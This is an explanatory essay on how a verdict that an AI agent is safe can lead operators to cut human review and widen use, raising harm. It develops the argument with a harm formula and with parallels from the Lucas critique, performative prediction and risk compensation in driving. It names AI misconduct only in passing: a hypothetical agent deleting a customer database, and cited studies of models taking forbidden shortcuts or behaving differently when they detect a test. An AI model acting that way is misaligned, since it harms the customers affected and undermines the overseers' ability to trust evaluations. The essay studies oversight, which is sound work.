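# When declaring an AI system safe changes the conditions that made it safe

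## How a safety verdict can undo itself

Companies that build AI systems test them before release and use the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tests measure how a system behaves with the users, permissions and human monitoring it has at the time. A good result often gives people a reason to change those conditions.

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that carries out long tasks on a computer by editing files, running commands and sending messages. During a trial, an employee reads every action the agent proposes and approves or rejects it. The agent occasionally proposes something dangerous, such as deleting a customer database, and the employee nearly always stops it. The trial ends well, and the company announces that the agent is safe. Customers start using it five times as much, while managers move most of the reviewers to other work because they see little need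 to supervise a safe agent. Some months later, the agent deletes a customer database. The agent hasn't changed since the trial, and the company described the trial honestly. But the agent was safe because employees reviewed its actions, and the announcement led managers to remove most of that review.

### The verdict and the response

The company's announcement is a *safety verdict*: a conclusion that a system's risk is acceptable, which other people act on. A safety verdict can also be internal, such as a memo that lets a team switch on a feature.

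A verdict holds for particular *operating conditions*, which are the scale of use, the permissions, the tasks and the oversight under which the system runs. *Oversight* is any checking, by people or software, that can notice or stop a harmful action. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems already in use, recommends asking what claim a score supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions. In the example, the claim was that very few dangerous actions get through, and the condition was that a person read each one. The *deployment response* is the change in operating conditions that a verdict causes. A *reflexive assessment* is one whose result changes the operating conditions it depends on.

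Once a system is judged safe, people may use it more widely, give it more autonomy by letting it do more without approving each step, or reduce oversight. A single verdict can lead to all three. Anthropic reported in the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* that the model had proved so reliable in testing and early internal use that staff came to use it broadly, often with greater affordances and less human interaction than earlier models.

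More autonomy usually means less oversight, but not always. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the coding agent's auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check, so the agent gains autonomy while software takes over the checking. People can also change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence about safety, because the most common reason for interrupting was to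 supply missing technical context or corrections, which has little to do with stopping dangerous actions.

AI agents also cut back on checks, and doing so can be reasonable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents could check a teammate's work at a cost. The more capable agents checked a partner with a good record roughly 60–85% less than versions of the same models that had no memory of the record. Agents that went on checking everything spent more and hesitated longer, and they were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. So a manager who reduces oversight of a reliable system is often following a sensible rule. But checking also supplies the information that would show when the rule has stopped being sensible. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the agent's individual permission messages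 easy to understand, but after bypassing permissions was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

### Counting the harm

A short formula keeps track of what each response does:

H = n × a × (1 − c) × s

Here H is the expected harm over some period, n is the number of sessions, a is the average number of dangerous attempts per session, c is the share of those attempts that oversight catches, and s is the average harm from each attempt that gets through.

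In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 sessions, 1% contain a dangerous attempt, which makes ten attempts. If reviewers catch 90%, one gets through, and with s set to 1 the expected harm is 1. After the verdict there are 5,000 sessions and fifty attempts. The thinner team of reviewers catches 80%, so ten get through and H = 10. The model has not changed, and a is still 1%. Expected harm has grown tenfold because use grew fivefold and the share of attempts that reviewers miss doubled.

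A fall in oversight from 90% to 80% doubles the harm because the formula uses 1 − c, the part that oversight misses, which rises from 10% to 20%. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles the harm, and a fall from 99.9% to 99% multiplies it by ten. The better the oversight was during the test, the more a small drop multiplies the harm.

More autonomy has no variable of its own because it can affect several at once. Longer sessions raise a by giving more chances for a dangerous attempt. Fewer stopping points can lower c. Wider permissions raise s by letting one bad action reach further. If s also doubled in the example, H would be 20.

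*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) derives a closely related formula. It gives the expected loss per decision as P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H], which is the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, times the average severity of the harm. The three factors correspond roughly to a, 1 − c and s. There is no n because the formula covers a single decision, so it doesn't account for wider use. The paper also assumes that the automation level doesn't affect how often the system fails, which lets an organisation work on the model and its deployment controls independently.

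In a reflexive assessment, people choose how much to automate based on the measured failure rate. Srivastava and Sah's results suggest this. The automation level that minimises an organisation's total cost is lower when failures are more likely, so a safer model makes more automation worthwhile.

How much more an organisation automates when its system fails less often depends on the costs. Suppose each step up in automation saves the same amount of money, while the chance that a failure gets through rises with the square of the automation level. If the failure rate then halves, the cheapest level of automation doubles (as long as there is room to double it). Expected harm doubles too, because there are half as many failures but each is four times as likely to get through. The organisation still comes out ahead, because it saves more than the extra harm costs. If somebody else bears the harm,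 the organisation has reason to automate even further. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes such a split between who benefits and who bears the harm, for agents that can cheaply undo their mistakes. The developer gains speed, while another party pays for the computing and bears the systemic risk of constant rollbacks.

All of this can happen without anyone being careless. But the formula is crude. It adds up averages, so it helps little with a single catastrophic failure, and *a* can be very hard to estimate when dangerous attempts are rare.

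### How much of the gain survives

Judging whether a response has cancelled a safety gain requires a baseline. Suppose the agent in the example replaced an older model that made a dangerous attempt in 4% of sessions. Under the trial's operating conditions, the older model's expected harm would be H₀ = 4. The new model's expected harm under the same conditions is H₁ = 1, a gain of 3. After the deployment response, it is H₂ = 10.

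The *offset share* is the fraction of the gain that the response cancels:

offset share = (H₂ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₁)

In the example this is 9/3, or 300%. A share of 0% means the whole safety gain remains, and 100% means it has all been lost. A share above 100% means the better model causes more total harm in its new conditions than the worse model did in the old ones.

The *break-even factor* is the factor by which exposure can grow before total harm returns to its level before the improvement. It equals H₀/H₁, which is 4 here. Exposure is everything in the formula except the improvement, in this case n × (1 − c) × s. The drop in the catch rate doubled exposure, so the number of sessions could only double before harm returned to its earlier level, but it grew fivefold.

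If exposure grows by a factor of k and the break-even factor is B, the offset share is (k − 1)/(B − 1). Halving the harm gives a break-even factor of 2, a 90% reduction gives 10, and a 99% reduction gives 100, so increased exposure can easily cancel a modest improvement. Software can quickly spread to ten times as many users, and total harm then falls only if the improvement is greater than 90%.

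An offset share above 100% shows that a claim about total harm has become false, but it doesn't by itself show that the release was a mistake. In the example, harm per session is still lower than it was with the older model, at 0.002 (10 in 5,000 sessions) against 0.004. Each customer is better off, and the extra sessions presumably do somebody some good. If they replaced riskier ways of doing the same work, total harm across society might even have fallen. But for harms that reach beyond the user, such as a cyberattack on a third party, the total is usually what matters.

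If the company's limit for acceptable harm was 2, its verdict was true when announced but became false once customers and managers acted on it. A *self-consistent verdict* is one that is still true after people have responded to it.

### Other ways a test result stops being true

Several better-known problems also make test results unreliable, and they call for different remedies.

A measure can lose its meaning when people aim at the measure itself, a problem often called Goodhart's law. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives the example of smartphones whose software boosts performance during common benchmarks. Those benchmark scores were misleading from the start, whereas the result of the earlier trial was accurate.

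A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models sort records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. These scores measure only how well models can tell the two apart, and the effect on behaviour can go either way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. A reflexive assessment can go wrong even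 if the model behaves identically in tests and in real use.

Developers may update a model after testing it, or let it keep learning from its users, so that the model in use is no longer the one they tested. But an evaluation can also stop being valid while the model is frozen. The agent in the example was frozen throughout, and its expected harm rose tenfold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts changing models with frozen ones, but it goes too far in treating a frozen model's evaluation as valid until the next update.

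Finally, the world may change for reasons unrelated to the verdict. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) mentions shifting populations, hostile competitors and economic conditions.

The last of these is the hardest to distinguish from a deployment response, because the change can look identical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete. The assessment was reflexive if the operator added the tools because the evaluation went well, but not if the operator had planned to add them anyway. An assessment is reflexive when its verdict causes the change, so identifying one requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the verdict.

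If use would have grown from 1,000 to 2,000 sessions anyway, with either model, then H₀ should be 8 and H₁ should be 2, and the offset share falls from 300% to 133%. The response still does net harm, and the harm it adds falls only from 9 to 8. The share falls mainly because the safer model prevents twice as much harm over twice as many sessions, which raises the gain from 3 to 6.

The causes are difficult to separate in real data. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced jumps. A safety verdict that arrives with a new model would presumably produce a jump too, so most of the growth probably came from other things, such as users learning to trust the agent through experience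 and giving it more ambitious work.

Mistaking the response to a verdict for outside change can lead people to repeat a fix that doesn't address the cause. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a machine-learning paper about predictions that alter what they predict, as self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts do, notes that when people ignore this effect, it looks like ordinary drift in the data, and the usual answer is to retrain the model again and again. A company could fall into the same habit with safety tests. It sees incidents rising, blames a changing world, and brings the reviewers back for a new trial. The agent passes because the reviewers catch nearly everything, and the company then sends them away again.

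## Economic forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s. They had measured a relationship between inflation and unemployment, and some wanted governments to use it. But the relationship depended on what people expected governments to do. The dispute that followed is useful here because economists could test how much people's responses to policy matter in practice using decades of data, far more than anyone has for AI deployments.

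### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study finding that wages in Britain between 1861 and 1957 rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon put similar relationships, for prices as well as wages, into the large statistical models they used for forecasting. These models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

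Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off would not last. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, so they have to guess how fast prices will rise. If prices rise faster than they guessed, firms earn more for their products while paying the wages already agreed, and they hire more people. Once everybody expects the higher inflation, wages go up with it and the reason for the extra hiring disappears. The *expectations-augmented Phillips curve* puts this into an equation:

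u = u* − k(π − πᵉ)

Here u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is the unemployment rate when inflation matches that expectation, and k is how much unemployment falls for each percentage point of unexpected inflation.

Suppose u* is 6%, k is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everybody expects 2%. Unemployment is 6.5% in years when inflation happens to be 1%, and 5% in years when it happens to be 4%. An economist who plots these years finds the line u = 7 − 0.5π and tells the government that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 4%.

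| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Year 1 | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Year 2 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Year 3, if the government gives up | 6% | 2% | 8% |

The advice is right for a year. By the second year people expect 6% inflation, and unemployment is back where it started. To lower it to 4% again, the government would need 10% inflation, and then 14% the year after. If it instead returns to 2% inflation, unemployment rises to 8% until expectations come down, although the economist's line gave 6% for that rate of inflation.

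Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this into a general argument, now known as the Lucas critique. People decide how much to save, invest and produce based partly on what they expect policy to be. The equations that economists fit to past behaviour therefore depend on the expectations people had under past policy, and a new policy changes those expectations.

Lucas also gave a reason why the slope of the curve might change, as well as its position. When the price of their product rises, sellers can't tell whether people want more of it or all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to make more, so they respond to only part of the rise. That fraction is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, sellers respond to half of an unexpected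 rise. If an erratic policy then makes σ² four times as large, they respond to only a fifth, and each point of surprise inflation raises output by less.

This may not show up in the data beforehand. As long as average inflation and its variability stay the same, the economist sees a steady trade-off, and adding past inflation to the equation doesn't improve the fit. The safety trial in the previous section had the same weakness, because its result held only while the reviewers stayed.

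People's responses can also make a policy more powerful than forecast. Lucas analyzed a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The best estimates at the time treated any change in the credit as permanent, but companies that expect to lose a credit soon have a reason to buy now. Using the paper's figures, a frequent but always short-lived credit raises the amount of equipment companies want about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. For a credit that typically disappears for five years and returns for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas thought that allowing for delays in investment would lower these ratios somewhat, but the standard method could still be wrong by a large multiple.

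### What stays the same when policy changes

The economist's line, u = 7 − 0.5π, is a *reduced-form* relation, which describes how unemployment and inflation moved together without separating the reasons. The 7 is u* + kπᵉ, or 6 + 0.5 × 2, so it includes the public's expectation of 2% inflation. When people come to expect 6%, the 7 becomes 9. *Structural* parameters describe the underlying behaviour, such as how strongly firms respond to a surprise. Economists hope these are *policy-invariant*, meaning they keep their values when policy changes. In the example, u* and k are structural, and an economist who knew them and knew how people form expectations could have predicted every row of the table.

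Whether a parameter is invariant depends on the change in question. In the example, k stays the same when average inflation rises. If firms behaved like the sellers in Lucas's model, k would fall when inflation became more erratic.

In the previous section's trial of an AI agent, the result of one harmful action in 1,000 sessions is a reduced-form number because it combines the agent's behaviour with the reviewers' work. The share of sessions with a dangerous attempt is closer to a structural parameter because it stays at 1% when the reviewers leave, though it would probably rise if managers gave the agent longer tasks.

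Lucas accepted that the statistical models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, and adjusted them by hand when recent errors all ran in one direction. These corrections track gradual changes in behaviour quite well, but they don't help predict what a new policy would do. Lucas therefore thought that the models' short-term accuracy was no evidence that they could compare policies.

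Lucas proposes instead to estimate how people's behaviour depends on the policy they face. This is possible only for policies that follow a rule people know and understand. When a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, the public works out the pattern slowly and unevenly, and an outside observer can't forecast the result. Lucas concludes that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take the public into their confidence. Presumably, it is also easier to predict what customers will do with a safety verdict that states its conditions than with an announcement that a system is "safe".

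### Did the relationships actually shift?

The theory convinced most economists, but for a long time there was little evidence that it mattered in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. It also failed when they tested it on the demand for money in Britain, and they report that numerous other studies had refuted it for other relationships, so the lack of support probably wasn't just because few people had looked.

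Around 1980, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates much more aggressively in response to inflation. The critique should have applied to this change as much as to any other. Puzzlingly, simple models that predicted output and inflation from their own past values often seemed to work equally well before and after the change.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain this with artificial data from a model economy. In that economy people look ahead and the central bank changes its policy, so the critique was true by construction. Rudebusch then fitted one of the simple backward-looking models to the data, and it held up well despite the change in policy. This can happen if the policy changes are too small, or if people's behaviour depends on them too weakly, for the effect to show. In one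 version of the model economy, where people looked ahead a great deal, the coefficient linking output to its previous value varied by 0.28 across three different policies. When the economy was twice as sensitive to interest rates, it varied by 0.42. With more moderate assumptions about how far people look ahead, the shifts were much smaller.

So the critique can be correct and still make little difference. A deployment response might also be too small to matter, depending on how much the operating conditions change and how sensitive the harm is to them. That sensitivity is less reassuring for AI than it was for Rudebusch's economy, because a small drop in very good oversight can multiply the harm.

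Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, thought the tests were at fault. The usual one, the Chow test, checks whether separate equations for two periods fit the data much better than a single equation for both. It assumes that random fluctuations are equally large in both periods. But a policy that controls inflation better can also make the whole economy steadier, in which case the assumption fails just when policy changes.

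Lubik and Surico ran 20,000 simulations of a policy change like the one around 1980. The Chow test detected the resulting break in the inflation equation 9% of the time and the break in the output equation 3% of the time. This was hardly better than chance, since they had set the test to give a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing had changed. A version that allowed for unequal fluctuations detected the breaks 45% and 17% of the time.

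Lubik and Surico then tested American data from 1960 to 2005. The Chow test did not detect a break in output or inflation, while a corrected test detected breaks in output, inflation and interest rates. They dated the break in interest rates to 1980, in inflation to 1981 and in output to 1983.

I would put more weight on the simulation than on the dates.

The simulation is good evidence that earlier studies could easily have missed a real response. The dates are weaker evidence that the Federal Reserve caused the breaks, because other things also changed in the early 1980s, and output shifted almost three years after interest rates did. Even the corrected test detected the break in the inflation equation only 23% of the time when Lubik and Surico simulated a milder change of policy.

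A company that compares incidents before and after a safety verdict could make the same mistake as the early studies. If incidents are rare, the comparison may not detect even a large change in deployment caused by the verdict, so a finding of "no change" is weak evidence that the verdict had no effect.

Many economists responded to the critique by building models out of structural parameters, such as people's preferences and the costs firms face. Parameters labelled structural can still be unstable. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, argued that economists should test every model for stability, and presented evidence that some of the newer forward-looking models may be less stable than the backward-looking ones they were meant to replace. If a forward-looking model misdescribes what people want or how they form expectations, its parameters will shift when policy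 does. Estrella and Fuhrer also pointed out that a model that stayed stable through past policy changes may not stay stable through future ones.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, found that some of these parameters had changed over time. Many models assume that a firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its prices in each period. In American data, prices and wages seemed to be less rigid when inflation was high. That makes sense, since a firm loses more by leaving its prices alone when other prices are rising. But it means that a supposedly fixed feature of the economy varies with inflation, which policy affects. The evidence is far from conclusive. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had only 184 quarterly observations, and they warn that their method could mistake a change in the size of random shocks for a change in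 behaviour. They also let only one parameter drift at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether pricing changed because policy did.

### When a public forecast can come true

In these examples people respond to a policy, but they can also respond to a forecast. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described one form of this as the *self-fulfilling prophecy*. In his example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result. A forecast can also make itself false. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Similarly, a verdict that an AI system is safe can make itself false if it leads managers to remove the reviewers.

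In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the outcome. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* describes how three economists responded in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where voters may move to support the candidate who is ahead or the one who is behind. They accepted that a public forecast changes the outcome, but asked whether some forecast might still come true after people had reacted to it.

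Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and publishing the forecast p leads to the outcome R(p). The published forecast is correct if R(p) = p, in which case p is called a *fixed point* of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that R has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

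The proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The public's reaction is an unbroken curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge and stays inside the square. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the square, and ends on or below it, because the diagonal ends at the top. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

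For example, suppose some voters rally to whichever candidate is behind, so that a candidate whom a newspaper forecasts will get a share p of the vote actually gets R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 60% then leads to a result of 46%, and a forecast of 40% leads to 54%, but a forecast of 50% leads to exactly 50%.

The theorem fails if the reaction to a forecast jumps. Suppose every driver avoids a bridge when it is forecast to be at least half full and uses it otherwise. A forecast of heavy traffic empties the bridge and a forecast of light traffic fills it, so no forecast is correct. Real drivers differ in how much traffic they will tolerate, which smooths their combined reaction. A single company's reaction may not be smoothed this way. If the company removes all its reviewers as soon as the estimated risk falls below a limit, its reaction jumps at that limit, and there may be no estimate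 that stays true after the company acts on it.

Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing R, including how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Lucas found that the old policy models lacked much the same knowledge. There may also be several correct forecasts. In Merton's example, "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" each come true if depositors believe them. A forecaster with that much influence chooses what happens by choosing which forecast to publish, and accuracy can't settle that choice.

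### Retraining until the prediction holds

*Performative Prediction* shows when repeatedly retraining a model, each time on the data its last version produced, leads to a prediction that holds.

Suppose a bank charges a group of borrowers more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher interest makes the loans harder to repay. The default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. A model that predicts 4% therefore produces a default rate of 6%. The bank retrains it to predict 6%, and the rate becomes 7%, then 7.5% after the next retraining, approaching 8%. A prediction of 8% produces a default rate of 8%, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

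A *distribution map*, D(θ), describes people's reactions by giving the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The map has *sensitivity* ε if the data from any two models differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. The difference between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other.

Two more numbers describe the error that training minimises. γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. When the data shift, the best model can move further if β is large or γ is small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so the distance shrinks with every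 round and retraining converges to a single stable model. In the bank example, with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, which is why the gap to 8% halved each time.

If ε is larger, retraining can fail even though a correct prediction exists. Suppose the number of cars on a road is 125 minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 50 would be correct. But if a service first forecasts 60, it gets 35 cars. It then forecasts 35 and gets 72.5, then forecasts 72.5 and gets about 16. Each correction overshoots by more than the last. The company in the previous section was in a similar cycle when it kept bringing its reviewers back and sending them away. Retraining can also fail when ε is low. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the error has no upward curve, and retraining flips between two extremes however weakly people react. With limited data, their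 guarantee requires the stricter condition that ε is below half of γ/β.

A stable prediction can still be a bad one. The bank's model predicts the 8% default rate exactly, but half of those defaults happen because of the interest rates it led the bank to charge. The bank's data wouldn't reveal this, because every new batch matches the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A safety verdict could likewise hold true after people act on it, even if the level of harm it predicts is far too high, so someone still has to decide separately how much harm is acceptable.

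Perdomo and colleagues contrast stability with *performative optimality*, which means having the smallest possible prediction error after people have reacted. A performatively optimal prediction need not have the best consequences, or even match the true probability. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose it would land heads 70% of the time if the prediction were 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal prediction is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to about 0.183 because it makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

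Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *steering*, as opposed to learning, for a predictor reducing its error by changing the world. Steering gains little when people react only weakly to predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the error, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, the strength of that reaction.

The basic theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. This is doubtful for AI systems because trust builds with experience. Someone who has worked with an agent for a year without trouble may react to a safety verdict differently from someone who started yesterday.

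## Safer cars and riskier driving: the evidence on risk compensation

Drivers can respond to safety equipment by changing behaviour that a forecast assumed would stay the same, as firms and workers do in response to economic policy. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn how much sooner they can stop. Suppose a driver who needs 40 metres to stop leaves a gap of 60. With brakes that stop the car in 30 metres, the same driver may leave 45, which is still one and a half times the stopping distance. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes Gibson and Crooks's argument as an early account of *risk compensation*, which is riskier behaviour by people who believe they are better protected.

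### Peltzman and the first American safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields and dual brakes. Engineering studies implied that about 20% more people would die on the roads each year without this equipment.

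In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules. He based the estimate on accident data for 1947 to 1972 and on how deaths had varied with economic and other conditions. The two rates were almost the same, so the offset share was about 100%. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman argued that the equipment had made fast or aggressive driving less dangerous for the driver, so drivers did more of it. He couldn't derive the size of this increase from the theory, so his claim of a complete offset rested entirely on the data.

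Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that the data did not support Peltzman's conclusion. Peltzman had combined deaths that needed separate treatment and had used poor proxies for some of the factors that affect accidents. Motorcyclists, for example, get no protection from a padded dashboard, so if more people take up motorcycling, the extra deaths can look as if they were caused by reckless driving in safer cars. When Robertson separated cars from motorcycles and removed the poor proxies, Peltzman's own model showed that regulation had reduced deaths, with no change in pedestrian deaths.

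Peltzman later conceded much of this. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), he called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stood by the theory and said his critics accepted it too, disagreeing only about the size of the response in particular cases.

### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states passed them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a driver's seat belt can harm these people only by changing how the driver behaves. If belts make drivers reckless, these deaths should rise as more drivers wear belts.

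Cohen and Einav found that deaths inside cars fell as seat belt use rose, while deaths outside cars showed no significant change. To find this, they removed the lasting differences between states and then used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced. In a simple comparison, more belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars, and some earlier researchers had taken this as evidence of compensation. But people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. A company comparing its customers' AI deployments could make the same mistake. Customers probably keep the most reviewers on their riskiest work, which would make it look as if reviewers cause accidents.

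Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. If risk compensation explained the whole difference, riskier driving would be cancelling 46% to 73% of the expected savings. But a shortfall is evidence of compensation only if the forecast was sound, and Cohen and Einav blamed the forecast, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than belt use observed on the roads.

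Some states let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt. Unlike Cohen and Einav's other results, one version of their analysis found that these stricter laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. The effect disappeared in another version, and they did not explain it. Even if it were real, it would be modest. Around 5,000 people a year died outside cars and 35,000 inside them, so if every state had such a law, there would be roughly 440 more deaths a year outside cars and 2,100 fewer inside.

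*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with data up to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and most versions of the analysis again showed no effect on people outside them. A few showed an increase in deaths among those people, mainly the versions that gave more weight to populous states. Some compensation is therefore possible, but it seems unlikely to have cancelled most of the gain.

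### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They did very well on test tracks, and German crash records suggested that fitting them to every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. This is hard to check on the road because cautious drivers are more likely to buy antilock brakes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial that avoided this problem. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Both groups crashed at about the same rate overall but had different kinds of crashes. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated. Some overestimated what the brakes could do in certain conditions, and some paid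 less attention because they felt safer, as people who supervise reliable machines also tend to do.

Random assignment makes the equal crash rates much more convincing than Peltzman's comparison. But they show that riskier driving fully offset the brakes' benefit only if the brakes would have prevented crashes among drivers who hadn't changed their behaviour. If the brakes' advantage on a test track rarely matters in city traffic, there was less benefit to offset.

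American studies found no compensation. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with antilock brakes and one without, and the brakes made no significant difference to how they drove. The agency also observed speeds on public roads and found no sign that drivers had adapted to the brakes. Cars with antilock brakes seemed to have more single-vehicle crashes, but NHTSA concluded that riskier driving was not the reason. Taxi drivers use their brakes all day, but a month may be too short for an ordinary driver to learn what antilock brakes can do.

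### Racing drivers

Racing removes many of the differences that complicate road data. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal that researchers can watch the same drivers on the same tracks and in the same weather as their cars become safer (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007). Sobel and Nesbit did this for NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and found strong evidence of compensation (*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, 2007). They estimated that a 10% improvement in car safety leads to about 2% more reckless driving (quoted in Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015).

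If the chance of injury in a crash falls by 10% while crashes rise by 2%, total injuries fall by 8.2%, so the extra crashes offset 18% of the expected reduction. Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found, according to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8% for a 10% improvement, which would raise the offset to about 34%.

These shares count only injuries to drivers. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule on head and neck restraints for drivers led to more accidents on the track and more danger for spectators and pit crews. The restraints don't protect spectators, so the extra accidents leave them worse off, however much safer drivers are.

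*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying in a crash than to safety changes in general.

### Do people hold risk constant?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde thought that compensation is nearly always complete in the long run. In his theory of *risk homeostasis*, people keep adjusting their behaviour so that the risk they feel matches the risk they are willing to accept. A new safety device would therefore reduce accidents only until drivers adjusted to it. Lasting improvement would require changing how much risk people accept, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed.

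Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Building Speed recounts that insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and that deaths were back to their old level within two years. The switch does show that people drive more carefully when they feel in danger. But driving on the right is not inherently safer than driving on the left, so almost any theory would predict that accidents return to normal once drivers get used to it. Evidence for Wilde's theory would have to show the same return to normal after a measure that did make driving safer.

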